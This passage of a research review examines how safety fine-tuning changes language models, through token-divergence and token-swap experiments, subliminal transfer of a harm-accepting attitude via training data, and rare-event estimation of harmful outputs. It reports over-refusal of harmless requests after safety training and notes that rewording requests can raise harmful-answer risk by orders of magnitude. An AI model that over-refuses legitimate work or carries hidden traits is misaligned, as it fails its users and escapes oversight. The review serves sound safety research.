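Both kinds of training greatly improved the models' measured safety. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two 8-billion-parameter models. The two papers used different tests, so only comparisons within one model are meaningful.

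| Study and model | Version | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: DeepSeek | Before safety training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| | After safety training | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| | With harmless requests added to training | 96.1% | 22.3% |
| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3 | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| | Instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| | Instructions and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |
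| Ma and colleagues: Llama 3.1 | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| | Instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| | Instructions and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |

Many of the harmless requests in these tests superficially resemble harmful ones. All three models refused far more of the harmless requests after training, so part of the gain in safety may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything suspicious. Part of the divergence may also come from the format of the responses. Sun and colleagues first taught their models a fixed pattern of assessing the request, identifying and justifying the concern, refusing, and suggesting an alternative. A model that follows this pattern will differ from its earlier version at many positions, including some that have little effect on safety.

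Ma and colleagues also measured depth more directly, by testing whether their models recovered when a reply turned harmful despite a decision to refuse. Training improved recovery considerably in Llama 3.1 but only slightly in Qwen3. Qwen3 still scored higher on safety in the main tests, so a high score there does not require much depth in the reply itself. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies in every case, much like Qi and colleagues' base models after a refusal opening.

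Reasoning models can also show the older pattern. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a small Qwen3 model with the same model given safety instructions in its prompt. Across 500 answers to harmful requests, the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about 30. It was especially high at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". Differences in training cannot explain this early peak, because both copies had identical weights, so it shows where the safety instructions changed the model's next-token predictions.

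Fu and colleagues then trained models to match copies of themselves that had been given a safety prompt, and the training concentrated the changes on these early tokens. In all five models tested, this method balanced safety and reasoning ability better than fine-tuning on safe answers that the models had written in advance. Safety scores can therefore improve without a large divergence at later positions.

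Greater divergence at later token positions accompanied better safety scores in the experiments by Qi, Bach, Sun, Ma and their colleagues. But each intervention changed more than the depth of the tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from depth. Young recommends measuring both the KL divergence and the probability of recovery at several positions in a harmful answer. This would distinguish a model that is more likely to stop from one that words the same harmful answer differently.

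## Finding the positions that matter by swapping tokens between models

A high divergence shows where two models would continue differently, but not whether the difference affects the outcome. Researchers can test this by having one model write the answer while the other chooses the token at selected positions, then checking how often the finished answers are correct or safe.

### How a swap test works

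The most thorough version is in *Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. It repeats three steps for every new token:

1. Both models compute a token distribution from the same request and the text so far.
2. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is above a threshold, the second model supplies the token. Otherwise the model that is writing the answer does.
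3. The token joins the text, and both models continue from there.

In the forward direction, the base model writes and the tuned model supplies the swapped tokens. This tests whether the tuned model's choices at those positions are enough to produce its performance. In the reverse direction, the tuned model writes and the base model supplies the swapped tokens. This tests whether the tuned model's performance depends on its own choices there. The researchers can also cap the number of swaps, after which the writing model finishes alone.

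A forward test avoids the main weakness of token agreement because the base model has to continue from text that it mostly generated itself, rather than from the tuned model's answer.

The two directions are most useful together. In the earlier invented case of gradual change, the tuned model was slightly more likely to break off a harmful answer at every position, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.002 throughout. The Qwen team's thresholds for its main models were between 0.03 and 0.1, so no swaps would occur in either direction and each model would keep its own rate of harmful answers. That result would show that the difference comes from positions below the threshold.

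A forward test is also bound to succeed if the threshold is low enough, because swapping every token simply gives the tuned model. The paper proves a bound for a version of the test that uses KL divergence:

D(mixture‖tuned) ≤ ε · N,

where ε is the threshold and N is the average number of positions at which the base model kept its own token. With ε = 0.03 and N = 950, the limit is 28.5 nats, which is far too high to guarantee similar accuracy. Only an experiment can show how few swaps are enough.

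### Results on competition mathematics

The Qwen team tested its 32-billion-parameter base model with the two reinforcement learning recipes mentioned earlier. SimpleRL had left more than 98% of positions almost unchanged, and the stronger DAPO had left more than 83%. The table shows how many tokens the swaps had changed in an average answer when accuracy roughly matched the other model's.

| Test and recipe | Direction | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps | Tokens changed |
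|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| | Reverse | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| | Reverse | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 5.3% | over 14% | 13 (1.5%) |
| | Reverse | 12.7% | under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 5% | over 33% | 230 (6.5%) |
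| | Reverse | 32% | under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

These results agree with the smaller experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, in which changing about 4% of the tokens nearly doubled a base model's accuracy. They also show the reverse effect, in which the trained model loses its advantage when the base model chooses a similarly small share of the tokens. DAPO produced larger gains and needed more swaps.

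The counts leave out tokens from the trained model that match what the base model would have written. In the first row, the trained model supplied about 75 tokens per answer, but only 38 of them differed.

Accuracy rose or fell fairly smoothly as the number of swaps increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect, so no single token was decisive. The test shows that the swapped tokens matter as a group, but some of the 38 may have had no effect.

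On AIME 2025, the SimpleRL mixture scored just over 14%, slightly better than the trained model's 12.7%. The researchers suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference could easily be chance.

They also ran a control for DAPO in which the trained model supplied tokens at random positions, and accuracy improved much more slowly. This shows that the choice of positions matters, but the control is weak because the two distributions are nearly identical at most positions, so a token from the trained model changes almost nothing. A stronger control would make equally large changes unrelated to the training, for instance by using tokens from a third model that diverges just as much from the base model.

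Such a control would be especially useful in the reverse direction, where accuracy collapsed even though many of the base model's tokens were reasonable alternatives that a reader might consider interchangeable with the originals. The swaps may have removed choices the trained model had learned to make, or the interruptions themselves may have disturbed its reasoning. The forward results count somewhat against the second explanation, since those answers also mixed tokens from two models and they improved.

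Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did. The team trained the same base model on 42,000 worked answers from a DeepSeek reasoning model. The divergence was higher throughout the answer, and the tuned model more often chose tokens outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, supervised fine-tuning moved the model's weights about 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did. The researchers ran swap tests only on models trained by reinforcement learning, so we don't know how many of the changes from supervised fine-tuning affect accuracy. This gap is important because most assistants go through supervised fine-tuning.

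### Steering the base model or adding an ability

Lin and colleagues' method would label most of these high-divergence positions unshifted or marginal, because the trained model's first choice was usually already among the base model's top three. In the swap experiments, positions like these account for most or all of the gain in accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at "shifted" positions would miss most of the ones that matter.

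The results also support the view that tuning steers abilities the base model already has. The base model generated 88% to 97% of the tokens in the forward mixtures, and the swapped tokens were mostly ones to which it already gave a high probability. Even with DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top-ranked tokens at high-divergence positions had a probability below 1% under the base model. The Qwen team concludes that reinforcement learning leads the model to lines of reasoning it could already reach.

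But something "accessible" can still be very improbable. If a solution requires 38 particular choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.9, it makes all of them in only 1.8% of attempts. If the probability is 0.5, it does so about once in 275 billion attempts. Real problems can be solved in many ways, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty. Still, a model is not a strong problem solver if the right token is always among its top three candidates but it cannot tell which one is right.

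The forward test may overstate the base model's ability, because the trained model reads the whole text at every step and might pass on the answer through its swaps. Choosing among three options 38 times can convey about 60 bits of information, while an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and needs only 10. This is probably not the main reason the swaps help, since the first few already do and numerals are mostly low-divergence tokens. Researchers could check by forbidding swaps in calculations and final answers.

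### Swaps from a larger model

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a forward test with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the helper. They measured disagreement between the two models along the base model's own answers and found it concentrated in about 8% of tokens.

The summary measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every position has the same amount of disagreement and close to 1 if a single position has all of it. The average over six mathematics tests was 0.936. The coefficient would have this value if 6.4% of positions shared all the disagreement equally and the rest had none.

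The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the effect of tuning is, not how large it is. In the invented 300-token examples, it is 0.997 both when tuning cuts harmful answers from 90% to 1% and when it cuts them from 1% to 0.01%.

Shen and colleagues set the threshold for the swaps in advance, using 500 separate problems. The helper supplied a token only if the disagreement was above this threshold and well above its average over the preceding 64 tokens. The table gives averages over the six tests.

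| Version | Share of tokens from the helper | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| With swaps | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With more swaps | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| With random swaps | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| With swaps only at the start | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Small reasoning model | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
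| Large reasoning model (the helper) | – | 78.1% | 87.3% |

The paper reports that the 4% version recovers 91% of the gap between the small base model and the small reasoning model, based on the last column. Measured by the share of correct attempts, the 4% version recovers only 53% of the gap.

The controls are stronger than the Qwen team's, because they include swaps confined to the start of the answer. Swaps at high-disagreement positions did better than either control while using about a sixth as many tokens. But swapping in the helper's tokens at random positions also doubled the base model's accuracy, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger model writing some of the text.

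The main difficulty is that the helper has about 13 times as many parameters as the base model, so its tokens may reflect knowledge that no tuning of the small model would have provided. The experiment shows that a few good token choices can redirect a weak model, but not what tuning changed in that model. Shen and colleagues also tested two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each, using a fine-tuned version of the base model as the helper. There, taking about 20% of the tokens from the helper recovered about 91% of the gap. This comparison is more relevant, and it shows a much less sparse change.

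They also report that disagreement is highest where the base model is uncertain. This is partly unavoidable because they measure disagreement with cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence from the base model to the helper plus the base model's entropy (how widely its probability is spread). Two identical models would therefore have high "disagreement" wherever they were uncertain.

Among the tokens that could be classified, words associated with planning, including "but", "so" and "wait", made up 1.9% of the base model's text but 33.3% of the helper's contributions. Other researchers have treated some of these words as stylistic, and we can't tell from a list of words which description is right. In one example, the base model misread a word problem about football, answered 13.5 goals and then repeated itself indefinitely. When the helper inserted words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", the base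 model reread the question and answered 16.

A very small experiment shows more clearly how a few tokens can decide an answer. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught a model with 85 million parameters to add numbers up to a certain length, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers. Its typical mistake was to treat a long number as if it were shorter. The model was less certain at the tokens where it could make this mistake than elsewhere, and whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, its final answer was wrong too.

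Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weakened the KL penalty wherever the original model was uncertain, and the model learned to add longer numbers considerably better. They acknowledge that this does not address overconfidence. Fei and colleagues' Nudging method has the same limitation.

### Rare tokens that carry a hidden trait

Research on subliminal learning provides evidence from outside mathematics. In these experiments, a teacher model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, writes training data that never mentions it, often just lists of numbers. A student model trained on the data can still acquire the preference. Schrodi and colleagues traced much of this effect to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens.

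In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether such tokens also carry an attitude to harm. They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model in opposite directions. In a test where the model plays a manager who must choose between a goal and avoiding a risk to people, one copy avoided harm in 24.9% of cases and the other in 56.3%. They then had both copies write correct answers to ordinary questions, mostly in science, and trained smaller student models on these answers.

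Divergence tokens made up only about 2% of the positions in these answers, so two models can agree almost everywhere on ordinary text and still behave very differently when someone's safety is at stake. Both of these models had already been tuned, but a comparison between a base model and a tuned model could also miss such a difference if the reference text contains no relevant decisions.

To find out what transmitted the attitude, Tang and Yen excluded certain positions from the students' training loss. The table shows the percentage-point difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers.

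| Student | Nothing excluded | Random positions excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Excluding the divergence tokens removed 29% of the difference for one student and 59% for the other, while excluding the same number of random positions did not clearly reduce it. The exclusions did not significantly affect the students' accuracy on held-out questions. Whether a word was a divergence token also depended on context. The word "how" was one in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's.

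Much of the difference remained, though, and it must have come partly from positions where the teachers had the same first choice. One possible reason is that the teachers gave that choice different probabilities. In another experiment that supports this, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only supplied probabilities for the tokens. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often, by 7.4 and 9.1 percentage points.

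In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the effect builds up over many examples. They measured how much more probable each training example was under the teacher's hidden instruction than under neutral ones. This value correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a separate student on each for 200 steps, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. So a difference too small to notice in one example can still change a model's behavior after enough training.

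Excluding a position in these experiments shows what a student learned from it, whereas a swap test would show how the token at that position affects the answer it appears in.

### When the largest divergences are formatting

A search for high divergence can also find nothing of interest. The failed search in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on requests from real users. At each high-divergence position, the researchers had both models write 20 short continuations and had another language model describe the differences. In a request for an anniversary message, for example, one version always began its list of options with a heading and the other always used bold text.

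The scoring method probably contributed to this result. It divided the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies to adjust for uncertainty. This strongly favors positions where the two models put nearly all their probability on different tokens, a pattern typical of formatting habits.

In an invented example, the first model uses a heading 99% of the time at one position, and the second model does so 1% of the time. At another position, the first model starts a refusal 50% of the time and the second 5%. The KL divergence is about 5 times as large at the heading position as at the refusal position, but the score is about 43 times as large.

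The comparison was also between two releases of the same assistant, and much of what changed may have been formatting. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The search may have failed to find important differences because there were few.

Researchers also can't safely dismiss a token because it looks like formatting. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports a test in which a 7-billion-parameter base model continued from short openings, including two versions of "Okay" that differed only in punctuation and whitespace. On 200 unsafe requests, the model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time with one version and 42.4% with the other. A high divergence at a position is therefore a reason to test it, and swapping the token can show whether the difference matters.

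### A swap test for safety

No one appears to have published a test that swaps tokens in both directions on harmful requests. In Nudging, a tuned model supplied some of a base model's words, which is close to the forward half of such a test. But the method chose positions where the base model was uncertain, and its purpose was to produce good answers rather than to find which positions mattered.

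*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with a control. The researchers measured the token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter base model and its tuned version along the tuned model's answers to harmful questions, then selected the 50 tokens whose probability tuning had raised most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "or" and the comma.

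Next, they changed the scores of these tokens at every position while a model answered harmful requests. The paper says this was the base model, but draws its conclusion about the tuned model. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Change | The 50 selected tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Made more likely | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Made unavailable | 41.5% | 34.0% |

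Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a limited set of tokens, but the evidence is weaker than the 0.5% makes it look. Their change multiplied the odds of each selected token by about 148 at every position. This could make a model refuse everything or write nonsense, and the experiment did not include harmless requests. Random tokens are also a weak control, because most tokens in a vocabulary are so rare that even this increase would seldom make them appear. When the selected tokens were unavailable, 58.5% of the answers were still not harmful, so the model did not depend on those tokens alone.

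A proper safety test could follow the Qwen team's procedure with an open-weight base model and its tuned version. Both models should receive the same instructions, because a safety prompt given to only one could itself make their outputs differ. The requests should include harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as how to stop a Python process. In the study of opening cues, an apologetic opening made the base model refuse harmless requests like these too.

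The researchers would run the swaps in both directions and classify each complete answer as harmful, harmless, a refusal or incoherent. They should set the divergence threshold beforehand using separate requests, as Shen and colleagues did. Four controls would help them interpret the result.

| Control | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Swaps at random positions, continued until the same number of tokens has changed | Any mixture of the two models has the same effect |
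| Swaps of greetings, list markers and formatting, with similar divergence and at similar points in the answer | Changes of style have the same effect |
| Tokens from a version of the model tuned without safety examples | Any training as an assistant has the same effect |
| Swaps only in the first 10 tokens, and only after them | The effect comes entirely from how the answer begins |

The researchers should decide which tokens count as style before they see the results. If swapping those tokens changes the rate of harmful answers, the label "style" is misleading, as in the "Okay" example.

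Suppose a few forward swaps lowered the base model's rate of harmful answers to the tuned model's level, while the style swaps had little effect and the model still answered harmless requests. That would show that the safety difference lies in a small number of token choices, but not that the base model can recognize harmful requests by itself, because the tuned model would have determined when to insert a refusal.

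If only swaps in the first 10 tokens had an effect, that would support Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety alignment. If later swaps had an effect, that would show that the tuned model can also switch to refusing after it has begun to comply. If swaps had no effect in either direction, safety would depend on many small differences below the threshold, as in the gradual case.

The test would need a fairly large sample even for common failures. Detecting a fall in harmful answers from 10% to 5% takes about 430 independent answers in each condition, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes more than 10,000 answers in each condition.

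## Estimating rare harmful outputs

The harms that worry developers most may occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, so measuring their rate by sampling answers and counting the harmful ones can require too many samples to be practical. Statisticians have more efficient methods for estimating the probability of rare events, and researchers have recently adapted several to language models. These methods should make it possible to check whether two models that mostly choose the same tokens also give harmful answers equally often.

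### What a greedy answer leaves out

The quantity to estimate is query risk, the probability that a model's sampled answer to one given request is harmful. For a request c,

Q(c) = P( h(x) = 1 ), with the answer x sampled from the model given c,

where h(x) is 1 if a judge, usually another language model, classifies the answer as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

If we check only the greedy answer and it is a refusal, the request looks safe whether the chance of sampling a harmful answer is zero, 1 in a million or 20%. Comparing token distributions along that refusal misses the same risk, because it leaves out the continuations in which a less likely token leads to a harmful answer.

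*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful output greedy decoding misses. The study used 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test, none worded to get around safety training. Five tuned models each answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1.

| Tuned model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
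|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the greedy test found one harmful answer, while repeated sampling found at least one for 56 of the 313 requests. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

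The last column includes requests with only one harmful answer in 10,000, so it is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with no harmful answers would appear to have at least one. Errors at that rate are unlikely, since they would have pushed Olmo's figure far above 17.9%. But the judge may be less accurate on other models' answers, so some of the increase could still come from its mistakes.

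### What zero failures can show

If a request has query risk p, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 1,000 samples without a harmful answer are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a query risk as high as about 0.3%. To rule out a risk above 1 in a million, a researcher would need about 3 million harmless answers to the same request.

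Even low rates of harmful output matter when a model has many users. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one message in a thousand were a harmful request, and the model had a 0.3% chance of giving a harmful answer to each, it would give about 7,500 harmful answers a day.

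Estimating a rate takes even more samples than detecting it. With n samples and a true rate p, the relative error of direct sampling is roughly 1/√(np), so measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million samples. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, and then corrects for the substitution. The proposal is a version of the tested model that is more likely to give harmful output. Let p(x) be the probability of an answer x under the tested model and q(x) its probability under the proposal. With k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the proposal, the estimate is

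Q̂ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] · h(xᵢ).

Each harmful answer counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. If the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the tested model to give an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true query risk. The proposal produces an answer x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) to the average. The two q(x) terms cancel, leaving p(x) · h(x), and summing this over all answers gives the query risk. This works as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the tested model can.

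Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the proposal gives one half the time, and both produce the different harmful answers in the same relative proportions. Each harmful answer sampled from the proposal then has a weight of 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of about 3%. In contrast, 1,000 samples from the tested model would have a 90% chance of including no harmful answers.

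The method is unreliable when the proposal almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the tested model gives comparatively often. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all harmful answers, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the tested model and the proposal give answer x, and this sum becomes very large when q(x) is far smaller than p(x). Suppose the tested model gives plain instructions with probability 0.00001 and the same instructions inside a story with probability 0.00009, while the proposal gives the plain version half the time and the story once in a million attempts. In about 999 of every 1,000 runs, no story appears among the 1,000 samples, and the estimate is a tenth of the true risk. In the remaining run, one story with a weight of 90 makes the estimate about 900 times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average over many runs,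 but a typical run gives no sign that its estimate is too low.

Long answers make this worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios at each token. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 300 tokens gives a weight of about 2.6 trillion. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but two models can still look very similar at each token and be poor substitutes for each other over whole answers.

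An ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model gives them. Every weight would then equal the query risk, and one sample would be enough. Sampling from this ideal is usually impossible, so Angell and colleagues searched a family of less safe versions of each model for the one that came closest. Versions further from the original gave harmful answers more often but matched the original less well. The selected version had the lowest error for every model they checked.

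Their estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across all their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts when asked harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling throughout, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

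This check leaves out requests for which direct sampling found nothing, so it provides little evidence about risks far below 1 in 10,000. But the paper reports much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. That figure could be right, or the proposal could have missed the harmful answers that Phi-4 is most likely to give, as in the story example.

Judge errors can also distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the example with 500 harmful answers, a refusal has a weight of about 2, because the tested model nearly always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. If the judge mistakes one refusal for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 20 times the true risk. Reading the flagged answers with the largest weights would catch most such mistakes.

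### Other estimators

In an earlier comparison, Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs instead of rare outputs. They used small models with greedy decoding and estimated how often a random input would make a model rank a particular token first. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token and then reweighted them. Their extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or token scores and used it to calculate how often the token would rank first. Both kinds did better than random sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best.

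*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both input searches and extrapolation methods at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no triggering input and estimated zero. The leading extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats parts of the activations as independent when they may not be. Wu and Hilton had also calibrated the methods' estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

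Parulekar and Liu propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of 1 in a billion. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the leading extrapolation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that overestimates could score better. Overestimating may be reasonable in a safety audit, but comparing two models requires an error that is similar for both.

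Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to sampled answers, using only the tested model. Their method starts many answers in parallel and gives each an equal weight. At set points, it uses the model's internal activations to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies answers in sparse groups that seem likely to become harmful and drops some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, an answer with a weight of 0.001 might become 100 copies with a weight of 0.00001 each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful.

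The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Researchers can also reuse the same samples if they change their definition of harm, whereas a proposal distribution chosen for the old definition may rarely produce the outputs that the new one covers.

Another approach does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed the token scores of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with those of a less safe version. They measured how often various mixtures complied with a harmful request and extrapolated to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the original model's share of the mixture grew.

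Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that had no compliant answer in 100 samples, predicting which would have at least one in 100,000 samples. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples and did better than importance sampling. But the test measures how well the method separates riskier requests from safer ones, so its estimated rates could still be wrong by a constant factor. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

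### Rewording and the choice of requests

Query risk depends on the wording of the request as well as on the model. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 of their requests in 25 ways that different users might plausibly use. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

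The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked some results by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording a request can therefore change the risk of a harmful answer, even if individual estimates are off.

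The estimate also depends on which requests are tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts cause 12 models to use excessive computing resources, and the results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Excessive resource use isn't harm in the sense used here, but estimates of harmful outputs probably vary in the same way. An average over 313 blunt requests may not apply to actual users, who may ask for very different things.

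### Forecasting the riskiest requests

A developer can test thousands of requests before release, but users will send billions, and the riskiest of those may be far riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of requests to forecast the highest query risk in the large set it was drawn from. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme values such as maximums.

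They convert each query risk p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The central assumption is that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends the line. For n requests, the forecast is the score that one request in n exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The method then converts this score back into a probability.

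For example, suppose one request in 100 has a query risk above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The forecast risk is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

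Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, with up to 100,000 generated requests on each of 19 dangerous topics in chemistry and biology. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 requests. The table compares the average errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

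| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been far off. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they were less likely to give false reassurance.

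Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, because sampling enough complete answers would have taken too much computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. That is encouraging, but the forecasts extended only to 10,000 requests, and using the highest risk seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of only 0.47. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could replace the fixed sentence in larger forecasts.

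The forecast assumes that the test and the deployment include the same kinds of requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that even random sampling from the same source doesn't ensure this. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. Extending a line through the highest test scores can't reveal a kind of prompt that was absent from the test.

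Another test of the method used real user prompts labeled toxic, each scored by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but these consistent underestimates are a good reason not to treat the forecasts as upper limits.

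### Comparing query risk with token agreement

Researchers could use these methods to test the disputed inference directly. They would give a base model and its tuned version the same requests, with the same instructions. For each request, they would compute token agreement and the ratio of the base model's query risk to the tuned model's. Agreement would be a fair guide to how much tuning changed harmful behavior if the ratio stayed near 1 wherever agreement was high, but no guide if requests with 95% agreement had ratios anywhere from 1 to 10,000.

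No known study reports this comparison. Angell and colleagues tested only tuned models. Jones and colleagues included base models but pooled their results with those of the tuned ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that base and tuned Qwen models assigned to a harmful answer. The tuned model's probability fell further below the base model's as the text became more unethical. These probabilities do not measure query risk, because a model that is unlikely to produce one wording can still give harmful answers in other words.

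In Qi and colleagues' test of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests and the tuned model to none. By the rule of three, the tuned model's average rate on such requests could still be as high as about 0.9%, so tuning reduced harmful answers by a factor of roughly 75 or more. Lin and colleagues found high token agreement between the same two models, so high agreement and a large reduction in harm can occur together in real models, although the two teams used different requests. An average ratio can't show whether tuning left a few requests almost as risky as before.

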